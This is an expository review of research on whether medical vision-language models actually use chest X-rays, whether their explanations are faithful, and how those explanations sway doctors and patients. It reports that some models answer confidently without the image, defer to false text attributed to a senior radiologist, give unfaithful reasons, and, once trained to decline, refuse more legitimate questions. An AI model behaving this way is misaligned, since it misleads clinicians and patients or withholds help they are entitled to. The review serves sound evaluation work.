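It is harder to tell whether a model ignores an image it has received. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models. They labeled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model declined to answer without it. They then trained small classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of answer using the model's internal activity while it had the image. On radiology questions from VQA-RAD, a simple classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time on matched pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

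This suggests that some answers use the image less than others, but the labels are only indirect evidence. If a model writes "the heart size is normal" both with and without the X-ray, its answer counts as mirage-like even if it used the X-ray when it had one. The researchers propose that some mirages come from patterns in the text and others from a false image that the model builds internally, a hypothesis they say still needs a causal test.

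The way researchers remove the image also affects the result. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 questions from four collections of medical images, with four versions of each image. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, and for a version of it trained with rewards for correct answers to 23,000 questions about medical images.

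| Image supplied | Original model | After training on medical image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| Image cut into small squares and shuffled | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| Plain gray image | 43.5 | 46.3 |
| No image | 34.5 | 54.8 |

The original model did nine points better with a gray rectangle than with no image, although the rectangle contains no medical information. Models usually receive an image with each request, so omitting it can change how they answer. Researchers therefore also test with blank, noisy or unrelated images, as in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026).

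The training raised accuracy by 20 points when the model answered without images, but by only 2 points when it answered with them. A developer who measured only accuracy with images would have missed the larger gain.

### Replacing the X-ray

Replacing one patient's X-ray with another's avoids an unusual request, because the model still receives a real X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with one that had either the opposite label for the finding in question or the same label. The answer should change when the label is opposite and stay the same otherwise.

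In 452 cases where a radiologist had marked the finding, they also blacked out either the marked region of the original X-ray or an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the matching place on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed. RAD-DINO is a classifier that receives only the image, so its answers cannot come from the wording of a question.

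| Model | X-ray with opposite label | X-ray with same label | Marked region covered | Other region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO | 59.5 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

All four systems changed their answers much more often when the label changed, so they were using the image. They also kept about half of their answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite one. For MedGemma 1.5, the difference between the two kinds of replacement is:

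53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6 points

Because each question had one replacement of each kind, this difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 on the new X-rays. For MedGemma 1.5, it corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65%. The replacement test therefore measures both whether a model uses the image and how well it detects the finding. The difference would be about zero for a model that ignored the image, but also for one that relied heavily on the image and could not detect a faint pneumothorax line.

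Even a radiologist would probably not achieve this, because some of the labels are wrong. The average also hides differences between findings. The four systems changed 67% to 92% of their answers about pneumonia and consolidation when the label changed, but three of them changed only 2% to 6% of their answers about atelectasis. A chatbot's explanation can therefore include some statements that depend on the image and others that hardly depend on it.

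In a harder version of the replacement test, Zafar and colleagues swapped each image for the most similar one with a different correct answer. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The gap partly reflects the images, since two similar chest X-rays may differ only in a faint line, while two similar photographs can differ in something obvious. The models also had less accuracy to lose on the medical questions.

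Accuracy can also hide changes in the answers. When the researchers shuffled the squares of each image, the original Qwen model changed its answer to 48% of the questions, but its accuracy fell by only about 13 points, because some of the changed answers had been wrong before and some became right by chance. Counting changed answers is therefore a better measure of whether the image had an effect.

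### Covering the evidence

An explanation usually points to a place, such as the base of the left lung, and covering that place tests whether the answer depends on it. In April 2026, Sharma and colleagues took 300 Stanford X-rays that their models had not been trained on and blacked out the region that would normally show each finding. They used the same X-rays for the blurring tests and series of X-rays from individual patients for the reordering test. All figures in the table are percentages.

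| Test and result | Trained on spoken reasoning and marked points | Trained on spoken reasoning only | Original Qwen3-VL-8B | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region covered: still reports the finding | 4 | 6 | 19.6 | 47.4 |
| Pneumothorax only | 0 | 0 | 41.6 | 75.0 |
| Pleural effusion only | 20 | 10 | 75.0 | 0 |
| Blurred image: notes poor quality | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Low resolution: notes poor quality | 90 | 30 | 62 | 12 |
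| Series in correct order: describes the change correctly | 95 | – | – | 59 |
| Series in reverse order | 87 | – | – | 24 |
| Series in random order | 80 | – | – | 43 |

MedGemma 1.5 still reported the finding in 47.4% of cases after the researchers covered the relevant region. The model trained on radiologists' spoken reasoning and marked points did so in 4%. The version trained without the points did about as well (6%), so the spoken reasoning seems to account for most of the improvement over the original Qwen model.

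The comparison with MedGemma is less certain than the averages suggest. MedGemma's rates for individual findings are all simple fractions, such as five out of seven (71.4%) for pneumonia and three out of four (75%) for pneumothorax, so each may come from only a handful of X-rays. The best model's rates are all multiples of 10%, which may mean the models were scored on different numbers of cases. It is also unclear whether the test counted only findings that a model had reported before the region was covered. If it did not, a model that rarely reports disease would score well, which could have helped the original Qwen model.

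A model can use the image and still report a finding after the marked region is covered, because disease often leaves signs in several places. If someone covers the fluid in the lungs of a patient with heart failure, the enlarged heart and swollen vessels remain visible, and a radiologist might still suspect edema. This effect can be large. The RAD-DINO classifier receives only the image, yet covering the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. In 176 of the 452 cases, the same finding had other marked regions, which stayed visible.

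The opposite result can also mislead, because a model may stop reporting disease when a large black rectangle makes the image look odd. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three chatbots in their table answered "No" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Covering an unrelated area checks for this effect. Doing so changed 15.3% of MedGemma's correct answers, so only about 18 of the 33.5 points can be attributed to the marked region. Sharma and colleagues report no such check, so some of their best model's success could come from a tendency to stop reporting disease when part of the image is black.

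Covering a region also cannot show which detail in it mattered. Suppose a model reports a pneumothorax because it detects a chest drain, but cites a visible lung edge as its reason. If the covered region contains both, the model will stop reporting the pneumothorax, and its false reason will appear to pass the test.

### Blurred images and reversed series

Radiologists often have to work with poor images and say in the report when the quality limits what they can conclude. In the blurring test, MedGemma 1.5 commented on the quality of only 20% of the blurred X-rays and 12% of the low-resolution ones. A doctor who sent it a bad photograph of an X-ray would usually get an explanation with no warning about the image quality.

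The three other models noted the poor quality of every blurred image. But a model that reported poor quality for every X-ray would get the same result, and Sharma and colleagues do not say how often the models did so for sharp ones. About 41% of the radiologists' reasoning traces in their dataset concerned X-rays of less than ideal quality, so a model trained on them could learn to mention quality regardless of the image. The low-resolution test is more informative because the models' rates differed widely. The version trained with marked points noted the problem in 90% of cases, compared with 30% for the version trained without them.

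The reordering test checks statements about change over time. If a pleural effusion shrinks between Monday and Friday, the correct description is "improved", but it becomes "worsened" if the model receives the Friday X-ray first. A model that has learned that hospital patients usually get better could correctly answer "improved" for the original order without comparing the X-rays.

MedGemma 1.5 described the change correctly in 59% of cases when the X-rays were in order and in 24% when they were reversed, so it seems to have relied partly on an expected course of events. The model trained on reasoning and marked points fell only from 95% to 87%, which is good evidence that it compared the images. However, a stable finding stays stable in any order, and most of the findings that radiologists tracked in the full dataset were stable. If the test series were similar, a model could get many of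 them right by always writing "unchanged". Reporting the results separately for patients who improved or worsened would show whether this happened.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Image dependence and faithfulness can occur separately. If a model bases its answer on a chest drain but cites a lung edge, the answer depends on the image but the explanation is unfaithful. A model could also write "the heart is enlarged" regardless of the image, then answer "yes, cardiomegaly" because of that sentence. The explanation would be faithful because the stated reason produced the answer, but neither the explanation nor the answer would depend on the X-ray.

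*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to test faithfulness. Researchers can edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. They can add a misleading cue to the request and check whether the explanation mentions it. They can also change the image and check whether the original explanation mentioned the part that affected the answer.

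The study took the last approach with eight open models and more than 5,000 pairs of everyday photographs. In each pair, an image editor had removed one object from the second photograph. If removing a backpack greatly changes the probabilities of a model's answers, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack. The explanations did not do this reliably. Some left out an object whose removal had a large effect, and others mentioned one whose removal had hardly any. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects better than step-by-step reasoning written before it.

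These were not medical images, but the method would suit chest X-rays. An editor could erase a chest drain and leave the lung edge unchanged. If the model then stopped reporting a pneumothorax, and its original explanation had not mentioned the drain, that explanation would be unfaithful.

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) describes a study in which Moll and colleagues added misleading cues to requests they gave a model about chest X-rays: a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Cues in the text changed the model's explanations more than cues in the image did.

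### Editing a model's own reasoning

Bhowal and Mahanta edited the reasoning of LLaVA-Med 1.5 and MedGemma 4B. They gave each model 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD and based their main results on the roughly 500 in each set that had a fixed choice of answers. The test had four steps:

1. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and worked out which answer the new text implied.
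3. The researchers put the edited reasoning back in front of the model, with the same image and question.
4. They checked whether the model now gave the implied answer.

They gave the text back to the model in two ways. In the first, they presented it as outside evidence and told the model to trust it. In the second, they put it where the model's own reasoning would normally be, so the model continued from it as if the words were its own. The second method is closer to normal operation because a language model calculates each new word from the words already in its answer.

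| How the edited reasoning was presented | LLaVA-Med 1.5 | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| As outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As the model's own preceding words | 73.5% | 61.6% |

The figures show the percentage of answers that changed to the implied answer, out of those that should have changed. When GPT-4o-mini reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning, at most 3.3% of answers changed, so the models were responding to the clinical detail rather than the wording.

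By this measure, the written reasoning affected most of the answers in both models. This supports such explanations, but only to a limited extent. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words and often amounted to the answer itself. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the edited reasoning states that it is normal, the model only has to repeat that. The test also starts after the model has written its reasoning, so it cannot show where that reasoning came from.

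In this test, LLaVA-Med's answers usually followed its written reasoning. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, which asked for one-word answers, it answered "Yes" whatever the X-ray showed. The two tests used different questions and instructions, but together they suggest that a model's answers can closely follow its written reasoning even when the image contributes little to that reasoning.

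### Following the evidence or deferring to its source

A model might change its answer because of what the added text states, or because it defers to the person who seems to have supplied it, which is often called sycophancy. To separate these two causes, Bhowal and Mahanta kept the edited text identical and changed only the label in front of it. They also tested the text with and without the instruction to trust it. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

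| Label on the same text | LLaVA-Med 1.5 | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 36.3 | 55.9 |
| "Evidence" | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8 | 46.1 |
| A medical student's note | 25.3 | 42.5 |
| The model's own earlier finding | 18.4 | 45.9 |

Removing the instruction to trust the text lowered the rate at which MedGemma changed its answers by nine percentage points, so about a sixth of the changes were due to that instruction. MedGemma also followed text attributed to a senior radiologist slightly more often than text attributed to a student. LLaVA-Med showed neither effect clearly. It changed its answer least often when the text was labeled as its own earlier finding, which the researchers interpret as self-checking. A simpler explanation is that the model is sensitive to wording, since labeling the text a senior radiologist's note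 instead of "evidence" also lowered its rate of changed answers by 11 percentage points.

For MedGemma, most of the effect remained without the instruction, so following the instruction cannot explain all of it. But the word "evidence" also encourages trust, and every version of the experiment contains some wording that does. The experiment therefore separates reliance on the content from following instructions and deferring to seniority, but not from a general tendency to accept whatever is in the request.

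This readiness to follow false text is a practical danger, because if a doctor typed a mistaken finding into the chat, the model could repeat the mistake and explain it. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8% when the researchers gave it its own original reasoning as evidence to 47.6% when they gave it the edited version. Having the image helped somewhat. When the researchers replaced it with a gray rectangle, the share of MedGemma's answers that followed the false text rose from 55.9% to 68.3%. The same change raised LLaVA-Med's share by only 2.4 percentage points.

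When the researchers presented the edited text as outside evidence, both models followed edits to the side of the body less often than edits to any other specific type of detail. LLaVA-Med changed its answer to match the new side in 3.4% of cases and MedGemma in 26.3%. When the text replaced the model's own reasoning, these rates rose to 17.2% and 47.4%, compared with 86.0% and 74.3% for edits about whether a finding was present. Side was still the detail that LLaVA-Med followed least, but MedGemma followed edits to location and density even less often. The figures for side are imprecise because they come from only 29 and 38 questions, but they suggest that a model's final answer may not depend on the side named in its reasoning, so a doctor needs to check the side in both the reasoning and the answer.

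## How radiologists rate explanations and how readers act on them

A radiologist can give an explanation the highest rating, and another doctor can still make a worse decision after reading it. Testing whether explanations help readers get more diagnoses right therefore requires a different study from one in which experts rate the text.

To rate the text, experts should score it against the X-ray without knowing who or what wrote it. The set should include texts by radiologists, because radiologists don't give one another full marks either. To measure decisions, researchers need readers who diagnose X-rays with known answers, with chance deciding who sees an explanation and when. The AI has to be wrong in some cases, and the results for those cases need separate figures, because the overall effect depends on how often it is wrong:

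change in accuracy = share of correct advice × gain when correct − share of incorrect advice × loss when incorrect

Suppose an explanation raises doctors' accuracy by 5 points when the chatbot is right and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong (invented figures). If the chatbot is right about 90% of X-rays, doctors gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30, or 1.5 points. If it is right about 80%, they lose 2 points. The same calculation applies to each finding separately, so a model like CXR-LLaVA, which misses most cases of pneumothorax, could help doctors on average but harm patients who have a pneumothorax.

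### Blinded ratings of written reasoning

In the most careful rating study so far, from April 2026, Sharma and colleagues took 300 X-rays, half of them normal, for which they already had spoken reasoning from radiologists or trainees. They asked GPT-5.2, MedGemma 1.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for reasoning about the same images in the same format. Three senior radiologists who had not contributed to the dataset then scored every text from 1 to 5, in random order and without knowing its origin.

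| Average score | Human readers | GPT-5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Reasons support the conclusion | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factually correct | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Correct location | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The human reasoning scored highest on every measure, with the largest gaps in factual correctness and location. GPT-5.2 and MedGemma 1.5 had nearly the same overall score.

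Location scores also depended on whether the X-ray showed an abnormality. GPT-5.2 scored 4.20 on normal X-rays and 3.42 on abnormal ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.07 and 2.96. MedGemma 1.5 scored higher on abnormal X-rays (4.62) than on normal ones (4.03). The scores on abnormal X-rays are the relevant ones for a doctor checking a suspected abnormality.

An average score of about 4 can hide serious errors. MedGemma's 4.12 for factual correctness could mean that nearly every text scored 4. It could also mean that 78% of texts scored 5 and 22% scored 1, a score the researchers illustrate with a text that invents a catheter.

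The human readers may have had an advantage because they could see the patient's history for most X-rays in the dataset, while the models received the image. Transcribed speech may also read differently from a chatbot's prose, so the raters could perhaps guess which texts were human. The raters' scores were within one point of each other in 45% to 98% of cases, depending on the measure.

### Ratings of whole reports

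*CPVB-RG* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-writing program that compares an X-ray with an earlier one from the same patient. The program isn't a chatbot, but the review of its output, published in October 2026, is one of the newest by radiologists. The review covers 135 cases from clinical practice, chosen to include all 14 categories of finding. One radiologist assessed each report and two others reviewed it.

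| Assessment | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 82 | 60.7% |
| Correct apart from minor omissions | 39 | 28.9% |
| Some wrong statements or important omissions | 8 | 5.9% |
| Completely incorrect | 6 | 4.4% |

The paper adds the first two rows and calls 89.6% of the reports "overall correct". About one report in ten therefore had a serious fault, though with 135 cases the true rate could be from about 6% to 17%. Rare findings are also more common in the sample than in a typical hospital, so the rate in routine use could differ.

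The 89.6% is hard to judge because the review did not include radiologists' own reports for comparison. In a test by CXR-LLaVA's developers, three radiologists rated reports on 50 X-rays and rejected 12% of the human-written ones. In a larger study described in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, with 8,580 ratings of each. They found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the AI-written reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'.

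Preference ratings can make AI reports look even better. In another study in that review, at least half of the raters judged the AI report to be as good as the clinician's or better in 77.7% of cases from one collection and 56.1% from another. Both kinds of report contained clinically significant errors, so preferring one doesn't show that it is safe to use.

### More confidence after ten X-rays

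NVIDIA's developers watched radiologists use the explanations from NV-Reason-CXR-3B. The study included only two radiologists and ten X-rays, eight of them abnormal. For each X-ray, the radiologist first dictated a report without AI, then saw the model's list of labels, and finally saw its full reasoning with a finished report that they could copy and edit. A short distraction separated the steps.

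Radiologists took about 5.5 minutes to report an abnormal X-ray without AI and 2.5 minutes with the AI's full reasoning. The times for normal X-rays were nearly the same, because hospital software already supplies a standard normal report. The radiologists agreed that the reasoning made them more confident, and on a five-point scale they rated it about half a point higher for this than the labels alone. They rated it about 4.5 for correct statements and 4.7 for avoiding speculation. In one case the reasoning mentioned a shifted windpipe that a reader had overlooked, and in another it described a tube that wasn't there.

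The order of the steps makes the result for time less reliable. The radiologists saw the full reasoning only after they had studied the X-ray twice and written their own report. They could also copy the finished report, which would save time even if they ignored the reasoning. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026) describes a fairer design, in which three radiologists read 50 X-rays both with and without AI, and either reading was equally likely to come first.

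*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* gives no figures on whether the radiologists' diagnoses became more accurate. It reports that they agreed the AI had not biased them toward wrong conclusions, but a person who has accepted a false explanation cannot tell that it has misled them.

A doctor's confidence affects what they do next. A doctor who isn't sure whether a faint line is the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) may look again, ask a colleague or order a CT scan. If the chatbot explains that the line is a fold of skin, the doctor may become confident enough to move on. That spares the patient an unnecessary scan if the explanation is right, but if it is wrong, the doctor has skipped the checks that would have found the collapsed lung.

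### What doctors do with wrong advice

In 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. They opened each X-ray before they saw the advice. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice, while the other saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray. The table shows how often the physicians reached the correct diagnosis.

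| Advice | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The correctness of the advice affected diagnoses far more than the kind of explanation did. Two of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Physicians who received correct advice diagnosed it in 297 of 313 readings (95%), but those whose advice named pneumonia instead diagnosed it in only 26 of 115 (23%). Physicians received correct or incorrect advice at random, so the advice caused the difference. But no group worked without AI advice, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from correct advice helping and how much from incorrect advice hurting.

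Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct. When the advice was incorrect, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, though there were fewer of these cases. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that boxes save time partly by discouraging physicians from checking the advice.

Both explanations in that experiment were mainly visual, whereas *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) also tested written ones. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, advice with a heatmap of the regions that influenced it, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as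 pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same image network produced all the advice.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

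Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the advice was right, so the researchers could sort the cases into four kinds.

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Can reveal the AI's mistake | Can mislead the reader |
| Advice right | Can confuse the reader | Can convince the reader |

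The top right cell is the dangerous one because an explanation can describe a real pale patch in the right place and still attribute it to the wrong disease. In one of the paper's examples, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung, and accurate explanations led participants to agree. Participants were about 10 points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it came with a mostly correct written explanation than when it came with no explanation. A factually correct explanation helps when the diagnosis is right but can do harm when it's wrong, so a high score for factual correctness, like those in the blinded ratings, doesn't guarantee a better decision.

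Heatmaps and text worked best together. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, participants who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people can combine the two to work out whether the AI is right. For instance, a reader would have reason to doubt both if the text described the left lung but the heatmap highlighted the right one.

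These differences are modest and come from short explanations by a small model in an online experiment. Readers also have more chances to be misled by a model that is wrong 30% of the time than by a more accurate one. Specialist radiologists might be less swayed by the text, although the radiologists among the 220 physicians also agreed faster when they saw boxes.

### The explanations that doctors prefer

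The participants in *Fool Me Once?* liked the written explanations most. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4, they gave text an average rank of 1.85, text with a heatmap 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and the heatmap alone 3.11. They judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They trusted text most, but it also misled them most when the AI was wrong.

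*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a survey of 33 physicians. The physicians preferred a box on the image together with a written report, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. But across all the explanation formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. A hospital that chose a chatbot by asking its doctors which explanations they liked could end up with the most persuasive one instead of the most useful.

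Explanations may also fail to expose an AI's bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI that explained its answers, and the explanations did not help them recognize the bias. That figure combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanation, so we cannot tell from it whether the advice alone would have done less damage.

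### Experiments in which explanations helped

The strongest evidence in favor of written explanations comes from CT and MRI. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the answers.

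| Format | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| List of possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for its first choice |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors in the AI's answer. They may be right, but the radiologists may also have done better because GPT-4 was correct slightly more often. As the last column shows, it got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. If all the radiologists followed it, one extra correct answer could raise their accuracy by up to 5 points, and the gap between these two groups was 7.2 points. A fairer test would pair the same diagnosis with different explanations. The list did worst partly because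 its first choice was wrong more often. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news summary of the study, reports that lists also made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

The tasks were different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from *Fool Me Once?*. The CT and MRI cases came with a written description of the patient, which in the paper's example already states what the scans showed, including masses in the liver and swollen lymph nodes. A radiologist can check each step of GPT-4's reasoning against that description. Checking a chatbot's steps against a chest X-ray is harder, particularly for a doctor who isn't a radiologist. The step-by-step explanations were also long, at about 189 words, and gave several pieces of evidence that a reader could question.

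Explanations also helped radiologists read chest X-rays in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), where they looked for lung lesions on 50 images. Radiologists whose AI explained its answers had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those whose AI did not. Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms.

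AI advice can both help and mislead the same group of doctors, as the title of *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows. Average accuracy can improve, which is good for most patients, even while doctors accept wrong advice that they would have rejected on their own.

### Faster reading and its effect on accuracy

Several news outlets reported in March 2025 that a generative AI model had cut chest X-ray reading time by 42%. They were reporting on a study by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues in *Radiology*. Five radiologists read 758 X-rays from PadChest in two sessions, one without AI and one with draft reports from AIRead, a model made by Soombit.ai. The figures below come from HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* (2025), and the accuracy figures cover a subset of 258 X-rays.

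| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading time | 34.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds |
| Sensitivity for pleural lesions | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Sensitivity for a widened mediastinum | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Lowest and highest sensitivity among the five | 54.2% to 80.7% | 71.1% to 80.8% |
| Lowest and highest specificity among the five | 84.9% to 93.4% | 85.2% to 87.3% |

The drafts made the radiologists perform more alike. The lowest sensitivity rose by 17 points, while the highest hardly changed. The headlines left out a drop in specificity. One radiologist correctly cleared 93.4% of normal cases without AI but at most 87.3% with it, or at least 61 more false alarms per 1,000 normal cases. A hospital with inexperienced readers might accept that trade-off more readily than one with excellent readers. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*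 (2026) notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

In a related experiment, Hong's team gave five radiologists drafts from another model, KARA-CXR, for 756 X-rays. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that reading time fell by about a quarter. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* (2025), the radiologists also accepted more drafts without changes as the study went on, which the researchers took as a sign of growing confidence. The same trend would appear if the radiologists had begun to check less carefully. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by planting errors in drafts early and late in the study and comparing how many the radiologists caught.

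Time savings in live hospital work vary a great deal. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists in a 12-hospital system as they began to use AI drafts. The 11,980 reports they wrote with a draft, about four-fifths of them on chest X-rays, took an average of 160 seconds, compared with 189 seconds before. Colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started from a draft and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 reports written with drafts and 16 written without.

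This is some of the best evidence that trained radiologists can work faster with AI drafts and stay accurate. But only 400 of the 800 reviewed reports were on chest X-rays, which is too few to rule out a small rise in dangerous errors. The drafts did contain dangerous errors. In a separate check, Huang and colleagues found that the drafts had identified only 24 of 33 unexpected pneumothoraces serious enough for a radiologist to alert the patient's doctors.

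*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) reports a much larger saving from a hospital study, in which the median time to write a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Twelve seconds may be enough to confirm that an X-ray is normal, but it leaves little time to look for findings the AI missed.

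Time savings on apparently normal X-rays need particular care. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI shortened reading time only for images where it found nothing. Those images include any whose abnormalities it missed entirely, so readers sped up on the same group of images that contained these misses.

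AI drafts may help less experienced readers write better reports, as well as write them faster. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* compared two groups of junior radiologists who reported on the same patients. Reports that started from an AI draft scored 4.36 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.12 for those that did not. A senior radiologist then revised every report before the hospital issued it, a safeguard that patients would not have if a doctor used a chatbot alone.

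All these studies concern draft reports, which a radiologist has to compare with the image line by line while editing. A doctor who asks a chatbot "why?" may read the answer without checking it against the image, so the time savings and stable accuracy may not carry over to chatbot explanations.

### Patients who upload their own X-rays

Anyone with a phone can photograph an X-ray and ask a general chatbot about it, but there is little evidence on what patients do with the answers. The closest good experiment is about skin conditions. A team led by Orson Xu at Columbia University tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that assessed images of skin. Members of the public had to decide whether a mole was cancerous.

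Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) reports that written explanations had the largest effect on the public. They improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, more than any other kind of explanation, but misled people when it was wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that explanations of every kind helped the public mainly because people deferred to the AI, and that written ones raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong. The effect was much weaker in people with clinical training but did not disappear.

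Patients may depend even more on the text when the image is an X-ray. Most people have some idea what a worrying mole looks like, but few could find a lung edge or tell whether a shadow at the base of the chest is fluid. Patients also tend to have a photograph of a screen or a printout instead of the original image, and a chatbot may not warn them that the quality is poor. False reassurance could lead someone with a pneumothorax to stay at home, and a false alarm could send a healthy person to an emergency department. No one knows how often either happens. A useful experiment would show members of the public chatbot explanations of X-rays, some of them wrong, and ask whether and how soon they would seek care.

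## Reducing errors and limiting use

Few patients could spot a mistake in a chatbot's explanation of their X-ray, so they depend on its accuracy. Developers can try to prevent mistakes before the chatbot answers, reduce them while it writes, or look for them in the finished text. Most remedies tested so far reduce one kind of error but introduce another.

### Declining to answer

Ordinary software can catch some bad requests before the chatbot answers by confirming that an image is attached and that the patient number in the file matches the one in the request. It cannot do this for a photograph of a screen, so the chatbot also needs to detect when it doesn't have the right image.

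*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes TIDE, a training method from October 2026 that teaches models to decline to answer. It first trains the projector to match each question with the right image out of several. It then trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and one of a different kind. The correct response to the last three is to decline.

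The researchers tested ten models on 1,000 new questions from ten subject areas, including chest X-rays. When given a blank or wrong image, the models answered 45% to 88% of questions as if they had the right one before training, and 3% to 18% after. The table gives the average of four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
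| Different kind | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Refuses | 2.6% | 14.8% |

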